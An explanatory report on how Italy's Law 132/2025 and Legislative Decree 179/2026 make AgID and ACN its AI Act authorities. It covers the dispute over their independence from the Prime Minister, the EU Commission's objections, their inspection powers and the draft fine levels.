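# Italy's AI Act authorities under Law 132/2025: AgID, ACN and the dispute over their independence

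## What the EU AI Act requires, and what AgID and ACN are

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for a longer list of uses classed as high-risk, and leaves much of the enforcement to the member states, each of which must name public authorities to carry it out. Italy named two government agencies in Article 20 of Law 132/2025. The Agenzia per l'Italia digitale (AgID) looks after the digital side of public administration, and the Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN) is the national cybersecurity agency. Legislative Decree 179/2026 gave them their powers a year later.

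The dispute is over the fact that both agencies answer to the Prime Minister. Critics wanted a regulator that the government does not direct, like Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante). The strength of their objection depends on what kind of independence the Act requires, which varies by type of authority and type of AI system.

### From certificate to inspection

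The Act takes its procedures from EU product law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and medical devices. Suppose a company wants to sell advertisers software that infers emotions from the faces of volunteers watching test commercials. Emotion recognition is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so before the first sale someone must check that the software meets the requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most listed uses, the maker does this check itself. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, biometric systems are at present the only listed uses that can need an outside assessment, though AI built into regulated products can need one too. If the company has not applied the official technical standards in full, it must take its software to a notified body, an organisation (often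 a private testing firm) licensed to examine and certify such systems.

AgID, Italy's notifying authority, grants the licence. Under *Article 28* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the notifying authority assesses testing firms that apply, designates those that qualify, reports them to the Commission and the other member states, and monitors them afterwards. It does not examine the emotion software itself. Each designation covers only certain types of system, which have had codes since July 2026. A firm with only the code for emotion recognition cannot certify a system that identifies people at a distance.

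Once the software is on sale, a market surveillance authority oversees it. Suppose users complain that it misreads older faces. Under *Article 74* in the European Commission's edition, the authority can demand the technical documentation and the data the company used to train and test the system. It can get the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and has either exhausted the checks it can make from documents and data or found them insufficient. If the complaint proves right, the authority can order a correction, take the software off the market or impose a fine. ACN is Italy's general market surveillance authority. For AI inside regulated products, and for AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services, the Act's default is the regulator that already supervises those products or firms.

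The single point of contact is a market surveillance authority that also represents its country to everybody else. Italy gave this role to ACN as well. *Single Point of Contact*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator with the same role, describes it as the central contact for the AI Office (the Commission's AI enforcement unit) and for authorities in other member states. The July 2026 amendments expanded the role. If the emotion software runs on a general-purpose model from the same company, or forms part of a very large online platform, the AI Office will usually have sole responsibility for supervising the company. A national authority that suspects a breach can then only send the AI Office a reasoned request, which must go through the single point of contact. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

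### What Article 70 asks of every authority

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and allows the same body to fill both roles. The deadline was 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national choices, reports that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Italy's law came into force on 10 October.

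Member states must also give their authorities adequate money, equipment and people. The article requires enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law, but it contains no figures. Each state reviews the needs of its authorities every year and reports to the Commission every two years on their staff and budgets, "with an assessment of their adequacy". The government that funds the authority therefore also judges whether the funding is adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit, and the Board can discuss them and make recommendations. The first reports were due on the same day as the designations, and the next are due in August 2027.

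Much of the Italian argument is about the requirement in Article 70(1) that the authorities use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The requirement is meant to keep their work objective, and their members must do nothing that conflicts with their duties. These rules govern conduct. Article 70 does not specify who may appoint the head of an authority, how long the appointment lasts, or whether a minister may dismiss the head. *Recital 153* in the European Commission's edition leaves states free to appoint "any kind of public entity". A recital explains a law and is not binding, but this one makes it hard to argue that Article 70 excludes government agencies as such. However, an agency that obeyed a minister's order to drop a particular inspection would breach Article 70(1), whatever its legal form. The open question under this article is whether national rules allow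 such an order.

### The stricter rules in Articles 28 and 74(8)

Article 28 adds rules to prevent notifying authorities from getting too close to the testing firms. A notifying authority must have no conflict of interest with these firms, and it may not do the same work as they do or sell consultancy on a commercial basis. The officials who assess a testing firm cannot be the ones who decide on its designation. These requirements concern how the authority is organised, and a government agency can meet them as well as any other body.

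Article 74(8) sets a different rule for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, in migration, asylum and border control, and in the administration of justice and democratic processes, including systems meant to influence elections. It also covers biometric systems when police, border authorities or others use them for those purposes. To supervise these systems, a member state must choose either a data protection authority or a body designated under the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU law on personal data in policing. Under those conditions, the body must have its own staff and a separate public budget. Its members must act with complete independence and take instructions from nobody. They serve for at least four years and can be dismissed early only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the requirements of the post.

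The directive allows a government to appoint the members, so the obstacle is power over them after their appointment, not appointment by a prime minister in itself. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), a case on data protection authorities under an earlier directive, the Court of Justice of the EU held that state oversight breached the requirement of "complete independence" because the mere risk of political influence was enough, without proof that a minister had ever interfered.

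The requirements are stricter in these fields because the state is the main user of the technology, and a body under the government's direction would be inspecting the government's own police and border guards. The authority may also have to certify systems. When police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, Article 43 of the Act makes the Article 74(8) authority act as the notified body.

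The Commission seems to have read the provisions similarly. On 25 June 2025 Roberto Viola, the head of its digital department, sent the member states a letter with a questionnaire, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. He asked how each notifying authority avoids conflicts of interest, and which national rules give the Article 74(8) authority the status that the Act requires. He did not ask about independence under Article 70(1). A questionnaire is weak evidence, but the omission suggests that the Commission did not treat the general independence standard as a condition for designating an authority.

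### AgID and ACN

Decree-law 83/2012 created AgID in 2012 and abolished two older technology bodies, DigitPA and an agency for spreading innovation, according to AgID's *Determinazione N. 601/2021* (2021). (A decree-law is an emergency government measure that lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within sixty days.) The Prime Minister's office approved the agency's statute by decree (Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri, *Approvazione dello Statuto dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale*, 2014). Under the statute, AgID helps the Prime Minister draw up the three-year plan for information technology in public administration, writes technical rules and guidelines, monitors what public bodies spend on computing, and promotes digital innovation across the country. In 2014 it had 130 authorised posts.

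The statute gives AgID legal personality and administrative and financial autonomy, but places it under the direction and oversight of the Prime Minister or a delegated minister. The Prime Minister or delegated minister also appoints the director general, after a public call for candidates, for a renewable three-year term. The statute lists no grounds for removal and makes the director responsible for carrying out the Prime Minister's directives. Every January the director proposes a three-year agreement setting the agency's objectives, expected results and funding, which the Prime Minister's office or the delegated minister must approve. The budget and internal regulations also need approval. This arrangement is normal for a body created to carry out government policy on computers in public offices, as AgID was.

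ACN is younger than AgID and, if anything, more closely tied to the top of government. Decree-law 82/2021, *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di cybersicurezza* (Presidente della Repubblica, 2021), created it. The agency prepares the national cybersecurity strategy, runs the team that responds to cyberattacks, acts as the national authority for cybersecurity certification and vets cloud services for public bodies. It also inspects and fines operators under the cybersecurity laws, so it already had some enforcement experience when it took on AI.

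Under the version of the decree-law in force in November 2024, the Prime Minister has sole charge of the overall direction of cybersecurity policy. The Prime Minister also appoints and removes ACN's director general, after a decision of the Council of Ministers (the cabinet). Parliament's committee on the intelligence services and the other competent committees receive advance notice of an appointment but cannot veto it. The director general serves for up to four years, renewable for up to four more, and the decree-law again lists no grounds for removal. ACN's money comes mainly from the annual budget law, based on a need the Prime Minister determines, though ACN also keeps the proceeds of some of its fines. The dossier on the decree-law from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, describes the Prime Minister as being at the top of the whole system. ACN also houses a permanent cybersecurity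 unit, which ACN's director general chairs and on which Italy's intelligence services have seats.

The Garante, by contrast, is an independent administrative authority, whose members the government can neither direct nor dismiss. Under Italy's data protection code, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two of its four members for a single seven-year term, so parliamentary majorities decide who serves. EU data protection law forbids members to take instructions from anyone and protects them from dismissal except for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for office. The Garante's money comes from the state budget, as most of the agencies' money does.

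Neither agency would meet Article 74(8) on the basis of its founding law. The Prime Minister's power of direction is enough to rule both out, and AgID's three-year term is also shorter than the minimum. AgID could probably comply with Article 28, since its statute does not task it with certifying AI systems. However, the statute lets it earn income from agreements with other bodies, and an agreement with a testing firm it also supervises would be a problem. Reasonable lawyers can disagree about Article 70(1), because the founding laws do not expressly let the Prime Minister decide the outcome of a single inspection but do not forbid it. Those laws were written before anyone thought of these agencies as AI regulators, so the answer depends heavily on whatever safeguards the 2026 decree added.

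### What applies now, and what waits

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the digital omnibus on AI, left the duties on national authorities unchanged. Articles 28 and 70 have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Article 74 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

The omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems. For uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics, recruitment, policing and border control, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and the Council said the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Governments that missed the Article 70 deadline therefore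 helped cause the delay.

Enforcement of the other rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These are the bans, the transparency rules (for example, a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine), the duty to support AI literacy among staff, and the rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces itself. A new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies whose generators of synthetic images, sound or text were already on the market in August had until the same day to start marking the output as artificial.

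The emotion software, by contrast, needs no certificate until December 2027. The same date applies to the police and border systems under Article 74(8), so the authority that supervises them has a year before the high-risk requirements apply. High-risk systems already on the market by then must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

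## From the 2024 bill to Law 132/2025: the designation and the objections to it

The government picked AgID and ACN at the outset, and nearly eighteen months of argument did not change the choice, although some wanted a different general regulator. The cabinet approved an AI bill on 23 April 2024, according to *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, a legal commentary. On 20 May Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented it to the Senate, the upper house, as bill no. 1146. Article 18 named the two agencies, and Parliament later renumbered and lengthened the article.

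### How Article 18 became Article 20

The original article made AgID and ACN the "national authorities for artificial intelligence", divided the work between them, set up a committee to coordinate them and left the Garante's powers unchanged. It did not assign by name the formal roles in the AI Act, which had not yet appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

Two Senate committees did most of the rewriting. *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025) shows their text beside the original. They added a paragraph making AgID the notifying authority and ACN the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. They also recognised the financial supervisors Bank of Italy, CONSOB (securities markets) and IVASS (insurance) as market surveillance authorities in their own fields, as the Senate's EU affairs committee had suggested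 in November 2024. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025. By then, Article 18 had become Article 20 because new articles had been added.

The Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version on 25 June, by 136 votes to 94 with five abstentions. The comparison of the two texts in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows that the Chamber changed one paragraph of Article 20, adding AGCOM, the communications regulator, to the clause that preserves the Garante's powers. Agrati (2025), writing in July, found that the bill as a whole still did not differ significantly from the government's proposal, which is plainly true of the choice of agencies.

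Both houses must approve the same text, so the bill went back to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September 2025. President Sergio Mattarella signed it on 23 September. The official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, published it two days later as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). It took effect on 10 October, according to Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025).

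### What Article 20 provides

Under paragraph 1, AgID promotes innovation and the development of AI. It also defines and carries out the procedures for assessing, accrediting and monitoring the organisations that certify AI systems. ACN supervises AI systems, with inspections and penalties, and promotes AI in relation to cybersecurity. The two agencies jointly run regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies can develop and test a system under the regulator's supervision. They must consult the defence ministry about systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry about systems for the courts. The financial sector keeps its own sandbox scheme.

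Paragraph 2 translates these tasks into the AI Act's formal roles. Both paragraphs reserve the financial supervisors' role under Article 74(6) of the Act.

Paragraph 3 creates the Coordination Committee at the Prime Minister's office. Its members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the office's Department for Digital Transformation. Senior representatives of the financial supervisors attend when their field is on the agenda. The Garante and AGCOM have no seat, although the same paragraph requires the agencies to cooperate with independent authorities.

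Senate researchers suggested in a June 2024 briefing, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), that the law should at least outline how the committee works and which principles protect cooperation with the independent authorities. The constitutional affairs committee repeated the suggestion in July and the EU affairs committee in November, but Parliament did not take it up. Article 20 has no rule on the committee's agenda, votes or minutes, and nothing in it stops the government's official from raising a pending inspection at a meeting.

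Article 19 provides for a separate ministerial committee, which the Chamber added. The Prime Minister or a delegated minister chairs it, and it coordinates how the state steers AI research and promotion by bodies the state supervises or funds. The committee, which has no enforcement role, chooses which bodies it covers and can invite AgID and ACN to its meetings.

Paragraph 4 preserves the existing powers of the Garante and of AGCOM as Digital Services Coordinator, Italy's lead authority for the EU's law on online platforms, without adding new ones. The Garante can still act against an AI system that misuses personal data, but it gains no task under the AI Act. Paragraph 5 gives AgID a seat on the permanent cybersecurity unit at ACN.

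### What Article 24 left to the government

Article 20 assigns each authority its tasks but does not set out how ACN enters a building or calculates a fine. Article 24 delegated those rules to the government. Under an Italian delegation, Parliament fixes the subject, the guiding criteria and a time limit, and the government then writes a legislative decree with the force of law. Law 132/2025 gave the government twelve months from the law's entry into force. The EU affairs committee had proposed three months, to bring the decree closer to the August 2025 deadline. Legislative Decree 179/2026 is dated 7 October 2026, three days before the twelve months ran out.

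The criteria required the government to give the Article 20 authorities all the supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers in the AI Act, within the limits of their designation. The market surveillance authority had to have the power to demand information from providers, inspect remotely or on site without notice, and check real-world trials of high-risk systems. In setting penalties, the government could depart from the usual limits of Italian law and had to take account of the procedure that ACN already follows in cybersecurity cases. It also had to write rules for police use of AI. Before adopting the decree, it needed opinions from the parliamentary committees, the standing conference of the state, the regions and local government, and the Garante.

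None of these criteria mentions independence. Parliament did not ask for fixed terms for the people who decide cases, limits on their removal or a ban on instructions from ministers, though the government was free to add these guarantees.

### The Garante's claim and the opposition's alternative

In March 2024, before there was a bill, the Garante asked to enforce the AI Act. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to Parliament and the government that it had the necessary competence and independence. He pointed out that the Act protects fundamental rights and rests partly on the EU treaty's article on data protection, and that data protection authorities already supervise algorithms that process personal data. He argued that having a single authority apply both the AI Act and data protection law would make people's rights more effective.

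The Garante also had experience of regulating AI. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. The case for designating the Garante is strongest where AI is used to assess or identify people, as in recruitment or face recognition. It is weaker for AI in a lift or an industrial machine, where the main danger is physical and there may be no personal data.

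The Prime Minister's office asked for the opinion of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante). The Garante's four members adopted it on 2 August 2024 as *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024), when the bill had been in the Senate for more than ten weeks. Stanzione (2025), in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, also presented the Garante's views to the Chamber, on a text that still gave the general role to ACN. The Chamber did not change that designation.

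Opposition senators proposed a new national authority for AI and neurotechnology, the technology that reads or alters brain activity, instead of the agencies or the Garante. Their bill, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024), had thirty-seven signatories. Parliament could have written independence into the new authority's founding law, but the authority would also have needed a board, staff and money, with less than a year left before the EU deadline.

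Independence was only one of the opposition's complaints. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted against the bill in the Chamber. The title of its briefing, Partito Democratico's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lists a lack of resources, a lack of protection for workers and the insecurity of sensitive data as faults, but does not mention the regulators.

### The Commission's opinion of November 2024

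The European Commission's objection carries more weight, because the Commission can take Italy to court. Italy had notified the bill under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, which lets the Commission examine national rules on products and online services before they become law. In early November 2024 the Commission replied with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, which is a formal warning of a conflict with EU law. A detailed opinion extends the waiting period before adoption and requires the government to say what it intends to do, but it is not a veto.

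Burelli (2025), an EU law scholar at the University of Milan, identifies two other provisions as the formal targets: Article 5(1)(d), on favouring AI suppliers that keep important data in Italian data centres, and Article 23, on labelling AI-generated content. She separately discusses four other possible breaches of the AI Act. The notification procedure covers rules for products and services, which probably explains why the choice of authorities was not a formal target.

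The Commission did comment on that choice, however. The Senate's EU affairs committee summarised the comment in an opinion of 27 November 2024, which the Senate printed with the bill. According to the summary, the Commission pointed out that in law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice, and democratic processes, the authorities must have the same level of independence as Directive (EU) 2016/680 requires of data protection authorities.

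The sentence is awkward, and a reader could take it to mean that every AI authority must meet the directive's standard. ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial intelligence bill first approval by the senate*, a law firm's note, goes further and reports that the Commission "voted down" the bill, partly because AgID and ACN are "governmental authorities that cannot ensure full independence".

The narrower reading is much more likely. The four fields are those listed in Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which imposes the directive's conditions. The list cannot come from the directive, which covers personal data in policing and criminal justice and has no rules for elections. Article 70 does not refer to the directive, and the Commission's questionnaire of June 2025 made the same distinction. On this reading, the Commission objected to a bill that put the supervision of AI in general under ACN with no exception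 for the police, the border guards, the courts and elections, but it did not object to ACN inspecting recruitment software or chatbots.

That objection was sound, because ACN does not meet the directive's conditions. The clause preserving the Garante's powers gave the Garante no new task, so it could not solve this problem.

Parliament acted on several of the Commission's other points. It replaced the bill's own definitions with references to the AI Act, cut back the duty to inform patients and dropped the labelling article. The EU affairs committee had cleared the amendments assuming that Parliament would respect the Commission's opinion, but Parliament did not do so on independence. The final law names no authority that meets the conditions of Article 74(8) of the AI Act. For the ordinary courts, Article 15 of the law lets the justice ministry authorise the use of AI until the AI Act is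 fully implemented, after consulting the national authorities named in Article 20. ADVANT Nctm is therefore right that the amended bill left the Commission's point on independence unanswered, though it overstates that point.

### The government's case

The government defended its choice in a May 2024 impact analysis, included in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The analysis calls AgID and ACN "due autorità indipendenti" (two independent authorities). This is wrong in the sense Italian lawyers give the term, which they use for bodies such as the Garante and CONSOB. The analysis argues more convincingly that existing bodies already have the expertise, especially in a field as specialised as cybersecurity.

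A fuller defence would start with the agencies' experience. ACN already inspects and fines companies, and an AI inspector needs much the same skills in reading technical files, testing software and handling trade secrets. AgID knows how to write technical rules. A new authority would have spent its first year or two hiring people while the Act's deadlines passed. Ministers also answer to Parliament for what the agencies do, whereas nobody answers politically for an independent regulator. Finally, the AI Act requires authorities to act independently but does not require them to be a particular kind of body.

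The last argument is the strongest, and the text of Article 70(1) supports it for most AI systems. Law 132/2025 does not authorise ministers to interfere in a case. Article 1 of the law requires courts and officials to interpret it consistently with the AI Act, so an order to drop an inspection would be unlawful even without an express Italian ban.

But a rule against interference protects the agencies only to the extent that it can be enforced. A minister can influence a director general without a written order if the director general knows that the government will decide on a second term. Article 70(1) allows the agencies to be designated but does not protect them from pressure, so critics can accept that the designation is lawful and still want a different regulator.

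In 2023 Spain created AESIA, an AI supervisory agency attached to the ministry responsible for digital policy. The government's draft AI law of March 2025 gave AESIA a general role, but it assigned biometrics and border control to the data protection authority, the courts to the judiciary's governing council, and democratic processes to the central electoral board. Germany's draft law of September 2025 gave general supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, a federal agency within the economics ministry's remit, and created an independent chamber inside it for the sensitive fields. These choices do not prove that the Act permits them, but both of these large member states read it as allowing a body close to the government to do the general work while requiring special treatment for the Article 74(8) fields. Italy's law also gives the general work to bodies close to the government, but it makes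 no special provision for those fields.

The practical arguments for choosing AgID and ACN are less convincing. Expertise in cybersecurity is an advantage, but Article 70 also requires staff who understand data protection and fundamental rights, where the Garante had more expertise than either agency. Avoiding a new body is a good argument against the opposition's bill, but not against designating the Garante, which has existed since the 1990s.

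Choosing existing agencies did not keep Italy on schedule either. The bill took sixteen months to pass through Parliament, and the agencies waited another year for their powers. Federica Paolucci, a legal scholar, points out that Italy had already missed an earlier deadline. Each member state had to publish a list of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights by 2 November 2024, a task that required no new institution. Many states met the deadline or at least disclosed part of their lists, but Italy did neither.

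Funding is a further weakness, because the AI Act requires authorities to have adequate resources. In July 2024 the Senate's budget committee recorded the government's assurance that both agencies could do the new work with their existing staff and equipment. The committee also noted that AgID's 2024–2026 budget had already committed all of the agency's reserves to existing tasks. Article 27 of the law then ruled out new public spending, apart from a small pilot scheme at the foreign ministry. The lack of money also makes the independence problem worse, because an authority that must ask the Prime Minister's office for more inspectors is easier to influence.

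### Promoting AI and policing it

Another objection is that Article 20 makes the same agencies responsible for both encouraging and restraining AI. This objection would apply even if the agencies were independent of ministers. A body that will be judged by how many Italian companies adopt AI has a reason to regulate them leniently. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

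Article 20 avoids the worst form of this conflict of interest because AgID, which has the broad duty to promote AI, does not inspect AI products. ACN inspects them, and its duty to promote AI covers only cybersecurity. The risk with AgID is that it will approve too many testing firms, or weak ones, to speed up certification. Explaining the rules to a start-up does not compromise a regulator, and the AI Act itself combines help with supervision by requiring authorities to set up sandboxes and letting them advise small companies.

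Other articles of the final law give ACN roles that go well beyond advice. Article 18 requires ACN to develop initiatives that use AI to strengthen national cybersecurity, including agreements and partnerships with private companies. Article 28 lets it join consortia, foundations and companies with private partners if the Prime Minister authorises it. Article 23 allows up to €1 billion of public investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, partly to build "national technology champions". It also gives ACN representation on the governing bodies of the venture capital funds that invest the money.

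If one of those funds bought a stake in a company that sells AI for detecting intruders on power-grid networks, and a customer complained that the system was unsafe, ACN would have to investigate a company partly owned by a fund it helps to govern. A fine or a ban could reduce the value of the fund's stake. ACN's representatives receive no pay for the role, which removes a personal motive but not the institutional one. Because Article 70(1) bans conflicting activities, a careful agency would keep the two jobs apart. Law 132/2025 does not require this separation, and it has no rule that keeps ACN's fund representatives out of inspections of the companies in which their fund invests.

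## The powers AgID and ACN received in October 2026

Legislative Decree 179/2026 gave ACN the power to inspect AI companies and gave both ACN and AgID the power to impose fines. The draft version, at least, did not weaken the agencies' ties to the Prime Minister.

### From the cabinet to the official journal

The cabinet gave the draft preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. Its press release, Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), lists two draft decrees. The other, on liability and facial recognition, took effect sooner, on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

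On 3 July Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, sent the draft on the authorities to the Senate without the opinions of the Garante, ACN, AgID or the standing conference of the state, the regions and local government. In his covering letter, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), he promised to forward the opinions later and asked the committees to start at once because the matter was urgent. Law 132/2025 required the Garante's opinion only before the government adopted the decree, so sending the draft to Parliament without it was probably lawful. But the committees received the draft without any formal comment from AgID or ACN on their own powers. The AI Act's general start date was only a month away, so the government was more likely in a hurry than trying to avoid criticism.

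On 14 July, the Garante adopted a favourable opinion, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), with four conditions that all concerned its own role. It found the draft broadly consistent with the AI Act and did not object to the agencies' closeness to the government, although its president had asked in 2024 for the Garante to be given their role. The lack of objection slightly helps the government's case, but the Garante had little reason to reopen the question because it was reviewing the draft for data protection and Parliament had already chosen the agencies.

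The decree appeared in the official journal on 8 October and took effect on 23 October. The text had grown from 51 articles to 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), a summary of a newspaper article. The detailed provisions described here come from a June draft, Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, and the final wording may differ, particularly on fines, funding and the sandbox. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a legal commentary on the final decree, confirms the agencies' main roles and cites the same article numbers for them as the draft.

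### A year of tasks without powers

Between 10 October 2025, when Law 132/2025 took effect, and 23 October 2026, AgID and ACN had official roles but few means of enforcement. ACN could act as Italy's contact point and prepare for inspections, while AgID could work on its procedure for assessing testing firms. Neither could fine anyone under the AI Act, because the Act leaves the rules on penalties to each member state and Law 132/2025 had left the government to write them. ACN still had its cybersecurity powers, and the Garante still had its powers over personal data.

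The gap mattered most after 2 August 2026, when the transparency rules began to apply. For the next 82 days, ACN had no power to fine a company in Italy whose chatbot concealed that it was a machine.

Some of those breaches will never lead to a fine. The draft applies Italy's general law on administrative penalties, Law 689/1981, which forbids penalties for conduct that predates the law punishing it, to AI cases. A company that used a banned system over the summer and switched it off in September is therefore almost certainly safe from a fine.

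### How AgID supervises testing firms

Under Article 13 of the draft, AgID writes its own procedure for assessing testing firms and can get help from Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body, which already checks laboratories and certifiers in other fields. The AI Act lets the Commission and the other member states object before a firm approved by AgID starts work. They have two weeks if the firm has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. This outside check reduces the risk that AgID will approve weak firms to speed up certification.

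AgID then monitors the firm through regular and special audits, which the firm pays for. If an audit shows that the firm no longer meets the requirements, AgID must hear the firm's side and can then limit, suspend or withdraw the designation. Under the AI Act, AgID must also assess how this affects the certificates the firm has already issued, and require the firm to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted. AgID can also fine notified bodies, under a procedure it sets out in its own regulation.

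Article 29 of the draft is hard to reconcile with AgID's supervision of notified bodies. It lets AgID and ACN make agreements with notified bodies, among others, to develop the Italian AI industry, and puts AgID in charge of the cooperation with notified bodies. Such agreements have a basis in the AI Act, which provides for notified bodies to be partners in sandboxes. But AgID could end up promoting AI with a firm that it must audit and may have to suspend, and the article does not require different officials to do the two jobs. This makes the objection that Italy has mixed promotion with supervision stronger than it was under Law 132/2025, which did not mention such agreements.

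### How ACN handles a case

Suppose a call centre buys software that infers emotions from faces and uses it to watch its staff. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban already applies. An employee complains to ACN, as the Act allows anyone to do.

Under Article 16 of the draft, a complaint leads to a case unless it is manifestly unfounded. ACN can also open a case after a company reports a serious incident, after another authority reports a problem, or on its own initiative. The low threshold for complaints is a modest safeguard against political pressure. ACN would find it hard to justify ignoring a well-documented complaint about a company with political connections, although it could still investigate slowly.

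ACN can then demand documents and inspect the call centre without notice, on site or remotely. The draft gives it these powers by referring to the AI Act and to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on product inspections. That regulation also lets inspectors obtain samples under a false identity and take them apart to see how they work. ACN has the same powers over real-world trials of high-risk systems before they go on sale. It can ask for help from the Guardia di Finanza, the police force for tax and financial crime.

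If an AI system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, ACN orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within fifteen working days. If the company does nothing, ACN can prohibit or restrict the system. ACN can also act against a system that its maker has wrongly classed as low-risk, or one that meets every requirement but still endangers people. It can order the maker to fix formal faults, such as a missing CE mark.

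For now, most of ACN's cases will concern the bans and the transparency rules, because the high-risk requirements do not start until December 2027. A later task is to keep the national register that the AI Act requires, separate from the EU's database, for high-risk systems that help run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Article 14 of the draft gives this register to ACN. The government's argument from expertise is most convincing here, because ACN already supervises the cybersecurity of many of the same operators.

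### Fines and orders

The government's draft sets a different maximum fine for each type of breach. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Draft decree | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties of providers (makers) of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of non-EU providers' representatives | €12 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
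| Duties of importers | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties of distributors | €7 million or 1% | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency rules | €5 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of notified bodies | €3 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of organisations that use high-risk systems | €1 million or 0.5% | €15 million or 3% |

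The draft keeps the Act's maximum fines for breaking the bans, for breaches by providers and for supplying false information, and lowers them for everyone else. For an organisation that misuses a high-risk system, such as an employer with recruitment software, the maximum fixed sum is a fifteenth of the Act's. It is doubtful whether a member state may do this. The Act makes these breaches "subject to" fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, which suggests that a national authority must be able to impose fines that high. But the Act also requires penalties to be proportionate, and an importer or a user usually has less control over a system than its maker does. The draft sets no fine for a company that neglects its staff's AI literacy.

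The size of the offender matters a great deal. Take a banned practice, such as the emotion software in the call centre:

- If the call centre belongs to a company with a turnover of €1 billion, 7% is €70 million. That is more than €35 million, so the maximum is €70 million.
- If it belongs to a small firm with a turnover of €10 million, 7% is €700,000. For small and medium-sized firms the draft refers to Article 99(6) of the AI Act, under which the lower figure applies, so the maximum is €700,000.
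- For an individual, the draft halves both limits, to €17.5 million or 3.5%. Someone with no turnover therefore faces a maximum of €17.5 million, twenty-five times as much as the small firm.

The last figure would rarely apply, because an individual who falls under the Act will usually be working for profit, and a freelancer probably counts as a very small firm. A freelancer with a turnover of €100,000 would face a maximum fine of €3,500. The last figure could matter for a hobbyist who puts a banned tool online, such as one for making sexual deepfakes. The draft's highest fines cover the recent ban on such tools because they apply to the Act's whole list of banned practices.

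These are upper limits. The authority sets the actual fine using the criteria in the AI Act, such as how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must also consider whether the company broke a substantive rule or only a formal one.

For a minor breach that is still going on, the agencies can order the company to stop by a set deadline instead of fining it. If the breach has ended, they can instead publish a statement naming the company and what it did. A shop whose chatbot does not identify itself as a machine might get an order to add a notice within thirty days. If the shop ignores the order, it faces a fine up to a third higher than for the original breach, within the same maximum.

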